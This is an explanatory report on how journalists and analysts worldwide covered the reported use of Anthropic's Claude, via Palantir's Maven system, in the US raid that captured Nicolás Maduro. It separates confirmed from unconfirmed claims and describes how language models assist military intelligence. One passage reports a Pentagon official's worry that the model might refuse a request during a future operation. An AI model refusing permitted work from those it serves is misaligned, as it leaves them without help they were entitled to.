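# International commentary on AI in warfare after the report that Claude was used to capture Maduro

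## What was reported about Claude and the capture of Maduro, and what has been confirmed?

On 3 January 2026 US forces bombed sites in Caracas, the capital of Venezuela, and captured the country's president, Nicolás Maduro. On 13 February the Wall Street Journal reported that the forces had used Claude, an artificial intelligence (AI) model from the American company Anthropic, in the operation. Journalists and former officials in Germany, Pakistan and elsewhere took the report as a starting point for discussing the use of AI in Gaza, Iran, Venezuela and Ukraine, responsibility for what such systems do, and the role of international law. The Journal's report was short and relied on anonymous sources. Other reporters have since supported parts of it, and court filings have added a little more. Almost nothing is public about what Claude did in the operation, which is the point that interested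 commentators most.

### The raid

The US military's operation, called Absolute Resolve, took about two and a half hours in the early morning. According to AFP's *US strike against Maduro killed 47 Venezuelan soldiers* (2026), it began with bombing raids on military targets and ended when special forces flew in by helicopter and seized Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, from a compound. The US took both to New York, where Maduro pleaded not guilty to federal charges including narco-terrorism and drug trafficking.

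Most reports give the death toll as 83, a provisional count from Venezuela's defence ministry. The minister, Vladimir Padrino López, announced it on 16 January and said the dead included 47 Venezuelan soldiers and 32 Cuban soldiers, some of whom had belonged to Maduro's protection team. That leaves four others, and AFP noted that nobody had yet provided a full breakdown of civilian casualties. The figure corrected the interior ministry's 7 January count of 100, and experts were still identifying victims by their DNA in the week of Padrino's announcement. The US had seven wounded and no dead.

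### Anthropic, Palantir and the terms of the debate

Former executives of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought the industry was not taking safety seriously enough, as Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* recounts. Its main product, Claude, is a large language model, an AI system trained on huge amounts of text that can read, summarise, translate and write. When users connect it to other software, it can also carry out tasks without step-by-step direction. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of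 War.

Palantir is a data company whose software the Pentagon and federal law enforcement use widely. It builds programs for particular customers and often includes a language model to make them easier to use or to search through data. After talking to people at Palantir, the journalist Albergotti (2026) reported in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* that the model usually makes up 10% to 20% of an application. An analyst may therefore be using Claude even though the screen shows only a Palantir program. Anthropic put Claude on a Palantir platform for information classified up to "secret" in late 2024. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) describes how the Pentagon also used Claude through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and intelligence software, until it had to switch to other models.

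Much of the argument about such software concerns the kill chain, the military's name for the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. A decision-support system advises a person who then decides, for example by proposing targets for approval. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. No account of the Caracas raid describes Claude operating a weapon, but advisory systems also raise concerns about human control. Peter Asaro, co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told Scientific American that if humans decide on the final list of targets, the supervision campaigners ask for is present, but the humans may still come to rely on the AI to choose. He treats how carefully they check its suggestions as a further question.

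### What the Journal reported

The Journal's reporters wrote, in an article that the Greek outlet To Vima (2026) republished, that the military had used Claude in the operation to capture Maduro. They attributed this to "people familiar with the matter", who also said that Claude was deployed through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. The reporters did not say what tasks Claude performed. They added that other AI tools might have helped with unclassified work, and that officials had considered cancelling a contract worth up to $200 million because of Anthropic's reservations about some military uses.

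Nobody responsible for the operation confirmed the report. An Anthropic spokesman said the company could not comment on whether Claude had been used in "any specific operation, classified or otherwise", and that all use had to comply with its policies. The Pentagon declined to comment. Reuters could not immediately verify the story and received no immediate response from the Pentagon, the White House, Anthropic or Palantir (Méndez and Babu, 2026, *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*). On the first day, the claim rested on one newspaper's confidential sources. By December 2026, some of the separate claims were much better supported than others.

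| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| Claude was running on classified government systems before the raid | Confirmed |
| The military used Claude in the operation | Reported by several outlets, all from unnamed sources |
| It did so through Palantir | Reported by several outlets |
| It used Claude while the raid was under way, as well as beforehand | Reported by more than one outlet |
| What Claude did | Unknown |
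| AI helped to choose what to bomb | Unknown; the Journal did not report it |
| The use broke Anthropic's rules | Unknown |
| An Anthropic executive asked Palantir about the raid | Reported by several outlets; Anthropic disputes their account |
| Anthropic objected to the raid | Disputed, with little evidence in favour |

### How far other reporting supports the story

The most useful addition came from Axios, whose own two sources said the military had used Claude during the active operation, not just to prepare for it. *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* says that Axios could not confirm Claude's precise role and could not yet tell whether its use involved Palantir. A second Axios story, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, placed the use within the Palantir partnership, as the Journal had.

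Claude reached the Pentagon partly through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, and Albergotti wrote that this is how it came to appear on the screens of officials monitoring the seizure of Maduro. That detail fits the Axios account. The Washington Post's *After a deadly raid, an AI power struggle erupts at the Pentagon* (2026) cites a person familiar with the assault who said the military had used Palantir's technology and Claude to prepare for the raid. These accounts are compatible, since staff could have used the same program to prepare the operation and to follow it. But readers cannot tell whether the outlets spoke to different people, and four stories that share a source would be little stronger as evidence than one.

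One official has since come close to confirming on the record that Claude was used. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports remarks that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, made on a podcast in March. After learning that Anthropic had asked about the raid, Michael worried that the software might fail or refuse a request in "the next fight like this one", leaving US personnel at risk. That worry makes most sense if the software had mattered in the raid. But Michael was explaining why the Pentagon had fallen out with a supplier, which gave him reason to stress how much depended on the product, and he did not describe what Claude had done.

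Claude's availability is much better established. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company had been the first developer of leading AI models to deploy them on the government's classified networks (Amodei, 2026). He listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the military's uses of Claude. Any of these could have contributed to a raid of this kind, which makes the Journal report plausible, but the list does not show which of them did.

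### Did AI help to choose what to bomb?

Some summaries of the Wall Street Journal report added claims that it had not made. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026) told its military readers that the mission "reportedly included AI-enabled targeting" which helped with the bombing of several sites in Caracas. The Wall Street Journal wrote that the mission "included bombing several sites in Caracas last month". The next sentence is about Anthropic's ban on facilitating violence, and a reader could easily connect the two, but the reporters did not write that Claude or any other AI had helped to pick the sites. According to SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*, which summarises the newspaper's fuller coverage, the newspaper said it was not clear exactly how the military had used the model.

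A smaller reporting error concerned drones. The Journal's reporters wrote that AI tools can do everything from summarising documents to controlling autonomous drones. *US Military Used Anthropic’s AI Model Claude in Venezuela Raid, Report Says* (Christou, 2026), published in the Guardian, attributed much the same range of capabilities to Claude specifically. The article also gave the toll of 83 dead, though it said it was unclear how the military had deployed Claude. A hurried reader could still conclude that Claude flew armed drones over Caracas, for which there is no evidence.

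Months later, reporting still overstated what was known about Claude's role. In *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro*, Martinez (2026) presented a September 2026 appeals ruling as shedding new light on the matter. The judges referred to a "sensitive overseas military operation" without naming it. According to Martinez, they also mentioned Anthropic's suggestion that the incident may have occurred during a "kinetic operation" to capture a foreign head of state. That points to Caracas, but it doesn't show what Claude did there. Martinez acknowledges that the technology's specific function remains undisclosed, which is hard to reconcile with the "key role" in the title.

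Fox News was more careful, noting that neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon had confirmed that Claude was used. It said a system like Claude could, in such an operation, sort intercepted messages, summarise intelligence reports, flag inconsistencies in satellite images, compare travel and financial records to confirm a target's location, or work through what would happen if a convoy changed its route. These are sensible guesses, and the article presents them as possibilities.

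Albergotti was the most sceptical, writing in a passage marked as the reporter's own view that Claude "played no meaningful role" in seizing Maduro because the technology was not yet good enough. This claim seems to rest on how Palantir generally uses language models, as a modest component of a larger program, and not on knowledge of this raid. Even a component that makes up a tenth of an application might produce the one summary on which a commander acts, so the sceptical version is also unproven, though it is a useful corrective to the headline. Claude's exact role matters considerably for the commentary abroad, because a model that summarised intercepted messages raises different questions of law and responsibility from one that proposed buildings to bomb. No public evidence shows whether Claude did either in Caracas.

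It is also unclear whether the military broke Anthropic's rules, as many outlets implied. The Journal noted that the company's guidelines forbid using Claude to facilitate violence, develop weapons or conduct surveillance, but different terms governed the Pentagon's work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026 Palantir and similar partners worked under a policy with fewer restrictions, which allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. That policy still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, but no report describes either in Caracas.

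Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid* (2026) cites a source who said Anthropic had visibility into classified and unclassified use and was confident that all of it had followed the rules. According to the August court order, however, Anthropic has no direct visibility into how the Pentagon uses the model, cannot read military users' prompts, and cannot enforce its policy by technical means. The source may have meant information that partners pass on, in which case Anthropic's confidence depended on what Palantir and the Pentagon chose to tell it.

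### The question to Palantir

That may be why someone at Anthropic asked. The conversation after the raid soured relations between the company and the Pentagon more than the raid itself did, and the two sides describe that conversation differently.

A senior administration official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the military had used its software in the raid, and that this caused concern at the Pentagon because it suggested the company "might not approve if it was". In the second Axios story, the official said that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive, in a way that implied disapproval, "because obviously there was kinetic fire during that raid, people were shot". Albergotti reported that the exchange took place during a regular check-in between the two companies, and that the Palantir executive was alarmed and informed the Pentagon. An administration official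 later described a complaint rather than a question, telling The Washington Post that Anthropic had "expressed concern over the Maduro raid".

Anthropic denied this. It said it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, and had not discussed the matter with industry partners, or expressed concerns to them, "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". Its spokesman called the account given to Albergotti false. In the February statement, Amodei added that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations". The denial does not quite rule out a conversation, since a question to Palantir about where Claude was running could count as a routine technical matter. Ma reported that Anthropic had characterised the inquiry as routine, and the company rejects the Pentagon's interpretation of it.

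Nobody has published the exact words, so outsiders cannot use them to settle the point. The Pentagon's version passed from one unnamed executive to another and then to officials. Those officials gave it to reporters while pressing Anthropic to accept new contract terms. Some commentators left out the uncertainty. *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cited Axios for the statement that Anthropic had contacted Palantir to raise concerns about how Claude had helped plan and execute the operation. Axios had reported the disapproval as one official's interpretation, alongside Anthropic's denial, and had been unable to confirm what Claude did.

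The litigation has since produced slightly better evidence. In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic's products from its systems as a "supply chain risk". In the memorandum justifying this, Michael complained that Anthropic's leadership had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations. He later said in a declaration that this referred to a comment an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a software vendor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the Pentagon's file to show whether the executive had doubted Claude's ability to do the task, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. Michael did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop the use. Both sides accepted that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it moved against the company, that Anthropic had no objection to the use of its tools in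 that situation. An executive could have voiced private unease in January that Amodei did not share in February, but nobody has produced a record of it.

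## What did commentators outside the United States make of the report?

Outlets that covered the Journal report in February 2026 included the German public broadcaster ZDF, the Pakistani television channel Aaj TV, and Asia Times, which ran a piece by Stephen Bryen. Between them, they connected Claude's reported use in Venezuela with Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, and discussed human responsibility, international law and the risks of military AI.

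Bryen, an American and former deputy under secretary of defense, offered an insider's view in an Asian publication. On 3 January, the day of the raid, he asked in his newsletter, *Weapons and Strategy*, whether Cuba would be next. Two days later the newsletter carried an interview in which he said that Maduro "was being monitored hour by hour". Such close surveillance could explain much of the raid's success without any language model, although a model might help to sort what the surveillance collected. In March, Asia Times published *Anthropic endangers US national security*, an opinion piece against the company.

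The US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, two weeks after the Journal report. Commentators who mentioned Iran before then meant either the war of June 2025 or an attack that people feared was coming.

### Before and after the attack on Iran

Much of the coverage in the first days consisted of short news items. TRT World's *US military used Anthropic's Claude AI in Maduro abduction raid* (2026), published on 15 February by the international channel of Turkey's state broadcaster, is a one-minute read based on copy from the Turkish news agency Anadolu. ARY News' *AI Chatbot Claude Helped US Capture Maduro, Reports Say* (2026), from Pakistan, and Oneindia's *US vs Iran* (2026), an Indian video with a paragraph of text, followed the next day. EurAsian Times' *Oppenheimer Moment! U.S. Deployed Claude AI To “Extract” Venezuela’s Nicolás Maduro* (2026), a much longer essay by the editor of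 this Indian defence news site, appeared in mid-February. The Saudi newspaper Okaz based an article on Axios's account. The article describes Anthropic's contract talks with the Pentagon as still under way, so it predates their collapse at the end of February.

Oneindia's title warned that Iran "could be the next target" twelve days before the attack, which makes it look the most prescient of these commentators. The article's text mentioned only "other geopolitical flashpoints" and gave no information about plans to use Claude in Iran. The warning was a guess about American policy that came true, and it provides no evidence about what happened in Caracas.

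After the Iran war began, commentators started to treat Venezuela as the first of two cases of AI in warfare. The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank in Cairo, published *Between Maduro and Khamenei* on 3 March, three days after the attack that killed Iran's supreme leader. On 6 March the German broadcaster DW released a video programme, *How AI is being used in war in 2026* (Ditter, 2026), which grouped the Iran campaign and Maduro's seizure with surveillance by ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026) also linked Venezuela and Iran the same day. *Algorithms at war* (Ali, 2026), published in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah on 8 March, covered Iran, Ukraine and Gaza and gave the Caracas raid two sentences. Stokel-Walker's *Trump is using AI to fight his wars*, in the Guardian, called this use of AI a dangerous turning point.

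Two cases look more like a pattern than one does, but Ali notes that the reports about Claude in Iran and Venezuela came from the same newspaper. The Iran report makes the Venezuela report more plausible, since a military that used Claude within hours of the government announcing a break with Anthropic must have had the software close to its operations. However, it doesn't independently confirm what happened in January.

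The last of the nine pieces compared here came out in Argentina on 5 October, after the September appeals ruling. In *Inteligencia Artificial en operaciones militares*, written for the defence magazine DEF, Barón (2026) asked whether a language model can track down a geopolitical leader, which was still a reasonable question nine months after the raid.

| Outlet | Date in 2026 | Word for the event | Role given to Claude | Main concern |
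|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRT World (Turkey) | 15 February | "Abduction" in the headline, "capture" in the text | Used, but unclear how | Military use of the technology |
| ARY News (Pakistan) | 16 February | Capture | "Helped", but unclear how | A commercial product in a war |
| Oneindia (India) | 16 February | Capture | Reportedly used | The technology and where it might go next |
| EurAsian Times (India) | Mid-February | "Extracted", in quotation marks | Actively used, extent unclear | Machines deciding who dies |
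| Okaz (Saudi Arabia) | February | Arrest | Undisclosed, then "an active element" where decisions are made | The technology and the companies' ethics |
| Al Habtoor Research Centre (Egypt) | 3 March | Capture, extraction | Analysed intercepts and simulated the raid | A new kind of American military power |
| Ditter, DW (Germany) | 6 March | Apprehension | No specific task | AI in war and policing |
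| Ali, Daily Sabah (Turkey) | 8 March | Capture | "Allegedly used" | The company's dispute and the technology |
| Barón, DEF (Argentina) | 5 October | Capture | An open question | What a language model can do for military intelligence |

### Capture, arrest or abduction

The choice of word implies a view of whether the raid was legitimate. "Arrest" and "apprehension" suit the American position that Maduro faced criminal charges in New York. "Abduction" and "kidnapping" imply that the people who took him committed a crime. "Capture" comes from the language of war and leaves the question more open, which may be why most of these outlets used it. "Extraction" is military jargon, and EurAsian Times put it in quotation marks to avoid endorsing it.

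The strongest language came from Britain and Turkey. Christou wrote in the first sentence of a Guardian news report that the US had used Claude in an operation "to kidnap" Maduro. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which collects reports of alleged abuses by companies, listed the article under its own heading, *US military allegedly used Anthropic AI in Venezuelan president's abduction*. Compared with many headings, this one is harsher about the raid but more careful about Claude, whose use it describes as alleged. *Pentagon reevaluates Anthropic partnership after Claude AI reportedly used in Maduro raid*, published by the Turkish outlet Harici, uses the word "abduct".

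Turkish coverage used different words for the raid, so it does not establish that Turkey condemned it. TRT World used "abduction" in its headline, but the agency text below it used "capture", so an editor probably added the stronger word. Three weeks later, Ali wrote "capture" in a Turkish newspaper.

On 14 February, the Arabic news site Noon Post published a translation of the Journal's article, titled in English translation *The Pentagon Employs Claude in the Operation to Arrest Maduro* (Ramkumar, 2026). The translator rendered the Journal's "capture" as *i'tiqal*, the word Okaz also used. The usual English equivalent is "arrest", which Okaz used in its own English version. But Arabic speakers also use *i'tiqal* for detention without trial, so the word doesn't show that either outlet thought the operation lawful.

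Many outlets also called Maduro the "former" president. They took this from the Journal, whose description remains in Ramkumar's translated article. Maduro held office when the helicopters arrived, and EurAsian Times more accurately called him the "then-serving" president. The difference matters somewhat in law, because states owe a serving head of state protections that a former one mostly loses.

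The word an outlet used for the raid is a poor guide to what it claimed about Claude. TRT World called the raid an abduction but said Claude's role was unclear, while the Al Habtoor Research Centre called it a capture and described Claude's work in great detail. Evidently, something other than hostility to the operation led writers to exaggerate AI's part in it.

### How "reportedly used" became a stronger claim

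Some foreign media had credited AI with the raid before anyone connected it with Claude. On 6 January, the South Korean newspaper Chosun Daily ran a story headlined "U.S. Military's AI Precision Arrest of Maduro in Flawless Operation", which the Al Habtoor Research Centre's article lists among its references.

Outlets differed in how they described the Caracas raid as a "first". TRT World called Anthropic the first *known* AI developer whose technology the Pentagon had used in a classified operation. Oneindia called the raid "one of the first known uses" of commercial AI in a classified mission. ARY News wrote that it would be the first time "if confirmed". *USA Used Claude AI Model to Capture Nicolás Maduro*, published by the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, called it the "first confirmed case" of secret Pentagon operations using Anthropic's models. "Confirmed" is a stronger claim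 than "known" because it means that someone in a position to know has vouched for the report, and nobody had. Militarnyi's only source was the Journal, and the article acknowledges just before making the claim that the Journal relied on its own sources.

By contrast, *Pentagon may have used AI tool in operation against Maduro*, from another Ukrainian outlet, UNN, is more cautious than the Journal, which had stated the use as a fact and attributed it to its sources. In India, The CSR Journal's *AI Model ‘Claude’ Reportedly Used In US Operation That Captured Nicolas Maduro* (2026) included two caveats that had been available to every editor from the first day: Reuters had been unable to verify the report, and US officials had not confirmed it.

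Headlines often left out the caveats. *US Used AI To Capture Nicolás Maduro* (Amin, 2026), on the Indian site NewsX, had a headline offering to reveal Claude's "secret role" directly above a summary stating that officials had not disclosed it. ARY News varied in its certainty within a single short article. Its headline said Claude had helped capture Maduro, the text then said "if confirmed", and the last sentence called AI tools from private companies "integral to real-world conflicts". The article relied on another website's account of the original reporting. It mentioned the seven Americans injured in the raid but not the Venezuelans and Cubans who died.

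Okaz made a stronger claim than its evidence supported. It cited the Axios report that the military had used Claude during the operation itself, and acknowledged that Claude's exact role was undisclosed. It then said that the military had previously used the model to analyse satellite images and intelligence, which requires processing large amounts of data quickly. By the end of the article, AI was no longer a support tool and had become "an active element within decision-making rooms". The earlier steps have some basis, but the article contains no evidence that Claude took part in a decision, and analysing images for an officer is support work, however quickly the software does it.

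A later column in Okaz, written after the Iran war had started, described the Axios and Journal accounts as reports that "confirm" the use of AI. The columnist wrote that the raid's precision, speed and limited losses were still a mystery. Mentioning Claude alongside that mystery invites readers to use Claude to explain it. Venezuela's provisional count of 83 dead is also hard to reconcile with "limited losses", unless the columnist meant American losses.

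Other errors concerned what Claude can do. Like the Guardian, TRT World attributed to Claude what the Journal had written about AI tools in general, describing it as capable of "guiding autonomous drones". EurAsian Times kept the statement about AI tools in general but added targeting. The March opinion piece in Asia Times said that the mission reportedly used the Maven Smart System and that Maven contains Claude "for data analysis and targeting". Even if both claims are right, Maven has many uses, so its use in the mission doesn't show whether Claude proposed any targets in Caracas.

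### The most detailed account

The Al Habtoor Research Centre made the strongest claims, in an article describing Claude as the most significant technical breakthrough in the planning of the raid. Citing "declassified intelligence documents", the article says Claude analysed thousands of hours of intercepted conversations in Spanish and Persian for weaknesses in the Venezuelan chain of command. Analysts then supposedly discussed possible raids with Claude, which simulated events such as a cyberattack on the capital's power supply and estimated where the plan might go wrong.

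All of this is possible in principle, since a language model can translate and summarise conversations, and officers could use one to argue through a plan. But the centre doesn't identify the documents, and its references are mostly news stories, along with a Pentagon press release and an academic article on Gaza. If the US had declassified an account of Claude's work in Caracas, the central question of the debate would have been answered by early March, yet reporters and judges were still treating Claude's function as undisclosed in September.

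The centre's own description of the raid also suggests a smaller role for Claude than its conclusions do. It mentions months of surveillance by stealth drones, satellite images, intercepted signals and a CIA source in Maduro's inner circle, as well as more than 150 aircraft from 20 bases. The source and the constant aerial surveillance would have helped greatly in locating him. In one passage the centre describes AI as a "field commander" in both Caracas and Tehran, but in another it writes that the Caracas operation "merely used AI as an auxiliary tool". The second description is much closer to what other reporters found.

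Its account of the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, gives further reason for doubt. The centre says that Claude processed about 2.3 petabytes of data in 90 minutes, with a context window of one million tokens. The context window is the amount a model can take in at once, and a million tokens, or word fragments, is roughly four megabytes of English text. If the data were all text, Claude would have had to fill the window more than 500 million times, or about 100,000 times a second, far more than thousands of copies running at once could manage. Other software could have filtered the data first, but the article credits the model. It also gives 98.7% as both the accuracy of Claude's Persian translation and the accuracy with which the system predicted Khamenei's route. Ali, citing the Financial Times, describes a far less automated operation, a years-long Israeli intelligence campaign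 that included hacking nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras.

Claude may still have had a substantial role in Caracas, but the centre's article is not evidence that it did, however precise its numbers are.

Automated summaries also introduced errors. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the raid, *US Military Used Anthropic's Claude AI in Venezuela Raid Targeting Maduro* (2026), opens with a summary labelled as AI-generated. The summary dates the raid to January 2024, two years too early, and presents the use of Claude as a fact. The monitor classed the event partly because an article "explicitly states" that the military used Claude, but that statement is only as reliable as the newspaper's sources. The OECD warns against presenting the monitor's information as its official view, but anyone who searches the database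 for military incidents will still find the wrong year.

By September the exaggeration had appeared in a picture caption. Martinez's article on the appeals ruling ran beneath an illustration generated by Sora, a tool made by Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. The caption said the capture "required the use of AI", but neither the ruling nor any of the earlier reporting supports the word "required".

The number of outlets repeating a claim is weak evidence for it, because many of them worked from the same text. One sentence about anonymous sources and Anthropic's partnership with Palantir appears almost word for word in TRT World in February and in Ali in March. EurAsian Times closely follows the Guardian's wording when reporting that Anthropic refused to comment. The agency copy in TRT World did keep the important qualification that nobody knew how the military had deployed Claude.

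### The "Oppenheimer moment"

EurAsian Times offered the most ambitious interpretation, comparing the news to the invention of the atomic bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the American laboratory that built the first nuclear weapons and later argued for international control of them. The phrase "Oppenheimer moment" usually means a point when the makers of a powerful technology see what it can do and there may still be time to restrain it.

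The outlet took the phrase from Alexander Schallenberg, an Austrian foreign minister, who told a Vienna conference on autonomous weapons that their rise was "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation". According to EurAsian Times, he feared an uncontrollable arms race and a future in which drones and targeting software make mass killing almost effortless. He was not talking about Claude or Venezuela, but the headline and the essay's closing paragraphs apply his warning to the raid. The editor adds that the world may be crossing a line by giving machines "the power to decide who lives and who dies".

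The comparison has some merit, because Anthropic's leaders, like some of the atomic scientists, tried to limit what a government could do with a technology they had helped create. Other commentators' reactions also lend some support to Schallenberg's fear of an arms race. The Al Habtoor Research Centre predicted that rival states, having seen Caracas and Tehran, would have to speed up their own autonomous defences. Exaggerated accounts like that one could contribute to an arms race if governments believe them and rush to copy an American capability that does not exist in the form described.

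But the raid is a poor example of the line that EurAsian Times has in mind. Nobody has reported that Claude decided whom to kill in Caracas, and EurAsian Times acknowledges that there is "no clarity" about how far the operation depended on the model. The history of military AI in the same essay also suggests a gradual change rather than a single moment. The American military used a planning program called DART to schedule transport in the Gulf War of 1991, and in 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven to find targets automatically in drone footage. The essay then describes drones in Ukraine and Israeli software in Gaza that, according to a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, does in a week what once took about 20 officers some 250 days. If a line has been crossed, Gaza is a much better example than Caracas.

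The use of Claude was new because it is a general product that students and office workers also use, whereas Maven and the Israeli systems were built for military purposes. The shorter articles made this point more clearly than the essay did. ARY News remarked that people usually know Claude for writing text or analysing documents, and Oneindia described it as a tool designed for data analysis and research, "not combat". The evidence supports the smaller claim that a government can use an ordinary commercial model in a secret operation better than it supports the claim of an Oppenheimer moment.

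### The raid, the technology or the company

None of the nine outlets in the table focused mainly on the raid itself. Several mentioned the dead, and some of them used words that implied criticism, but they did not ask whether the US had been entitled to send forces into Caracas. This was probably because the raid was six weeks old when the Journal report appeared, and the news was about software and a contract. As a result, readers could learn a good deal about whether Claude's use had broken Anthropic's rules but very little about whether the operation had broken the law. Okaz came close to discussing the human toll when it noted that no Americans had died while Cuba and Venezuela reported dozens of deaths, but its writer called this a discrepancy between the two sides' accounts, although the two statements are compatible and together describe a very one-sided fight.

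Most of the nine were mainly worried about the technology, though they feared different things. EurAsian Times thought AI was developing much faster than regulation. An expert quoted by Euronews said that earlier US administrations had taken more care to set limits on such technology. The outlet also reported that the administration's 2025 budget law included $650 million for military innovation and a further $250 million for AI development. Others worried about human supervision of the software. *AI could be giving US lethal edge in Iran war*, a summary by the Romanian outlet Spotmedia of an analysis by Britain's Sky News, reports experts' fears that human oversight could erode. The Al Habtoor Research Centre, though enthusiastic about American capabilities, warned that Israeli officers in Gaza had faced so many suggested targets that approval became a formality. This is automation bias,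 the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough.

International law received less attention. Ali made the most specific contribution, pointing out that the law of war does not regulate AI directly. Mustafa Tuncer, an expert in international law at Turkey's National Defense University, explained that definitions of an autonomous weapon vary. He said the International Committee of the Red Cross defines it as a system that selects targets and uses force without human intervention. The Pentagon defines it as one that can do so once someone has activated it, even if an operator can monitor and stop it. Nothing reported about Caracas would make Claude an autonomous weapon under either definition. Much of the alarm about machines that decide to kill therefore concerns a different kind of system.

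Commentators paid more attention to Anthropic as its dispute with the Pentagon grew. Harici led with the dispute. In Britain, Fattahi (2026) argued in *Pentagon AI Integration and Anthropic* on 20 February that it was almost certain to set a precedent for the terms on which technology companies supply national security customers. The Pentagon wanted every model it contracted to be available for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Ali, writing in March, devoted far more of the article to the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI than to Venezuela.

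Okaz and EurAsian Times worried that AI companies would give in to the state. Okaz asked how the companies could reconcile their ethical promises with their growing partnerships with armies and arms manufacturers. EurAsian Times was more cynical, suggesting that companies uneasy about war still need defence contracts to gain legitimacy and justify their valuations. The Al Habtoor Research Centre worried instead that depending on commercial firms with civilian ethical rules weakens a military, and concluded that states need sovereign control over advanced models. Its argument is close to the Pentagon's, and the think tank is in a third country that might one day buy such systems itself.

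Chinese commentators had a further reason to be interested in Anthropic, which has accused Chinese firms of abusing its technology and has restricted their access to its models on the ground that these could help China threaten American security. *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*, a survey by the American think tank Atlantic Council, describes the open satisfaction of Chinese outlets when Anthropic then fell out with the American military. The survey concentrates on what is awkward for Washington, so it may not represent Chinese opinion as a whole. The reaction it describes had little to do with how Claude was used in Caracas. Those writers found the story useful because a company that had presented itself as a defender of American security was now in conflict with the Pentagon.

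## What does a language model do in a military operation?

Commentators who credited Claude with locating Maduro or bombing Iran were often describing a much larger system, in which a language model is one part. Palantir's Maven Smart System brings the intelligence together, image-recognition programs search it for military equipment, and staff used Claude to ask about the results in ordinary language. People who have studied the system disagree about how much else Claude did. The best evidence comes from the war in Iran, because almost nobody has described what the software did in Caracas.

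### How Claude reached classified networks

The public uses Claude over the internet, but staff who handle secret intelligence work on closed networks, where a supplier must pass security reviews before it can install a model. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to these networks, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It did so through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which links a language model to a customer's own data. Companies that buy the platform can choose from a catalogue of models, but users on classified networks could not, because for more than a year Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run there. Emil Michael later told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the Pentagon's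 dispute with Anthropic, according to Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

Suppose an analyst asks which air-defence units around a city have moved in the past week. The platform looks up matching records in the databases the analyst has permission to see, and the model reads them and writes an answer. The platform supplies the secret material along with the question, so the model does not need to have learned anything secret during training.

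Commercial users increasingly give language models long tasks to complete alone, but as of March 2026 the Pentagon was not using Claude this way. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that it worked more like a chatbot, sitting "on top" of existing software and appearing only in certain places. It was not connected to effectors, the military's term for anything that acts on the physical world, so it could not launch a weapon.

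### What goes into Maven and what comes out

Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 drone-footage programme. Google worked on the project until its employees protested in 2018, and Palantir took over soon afterwards. The original problem was that drones and satellites recorded far more than people could review. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of the company's images.

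The information was also scattered across several unconnected systems, and analysts sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the founding director of Project Maven, said staff had spent 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. Maven puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

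Image-recognition software then does the first search. Developers train it on pictures of particular objects, such as vehicles or aircraft, until it can find similar ones in new pictures. When the software detects a possible target in a live video, it draws a yellow box around it, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. This kind of AI is older than large language models and much narrower, since it can recognise objects such as missile launchers but cannot summarise a report.

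Once an analyst has a target, Maven lists the aircraft or other weapons that could reach it and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can order the attack from the same screen and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that the work used to take eight or nine systems.

Palantir built tools around the language model. One lets users upload documents and ask about them, another lets them set up assistants for particular jobs, and a third searches a library of disclosure rules to help officials work out what intelligence they may share with allies. Approvals to share intelligence are notoriously slow. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, described more ambitious uses to the journalist Katrina Manson. He said a language model can take in thousands of detections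 from the image software, look for patterns over time, and help an analyst judge what an enemy intends and how to respond.

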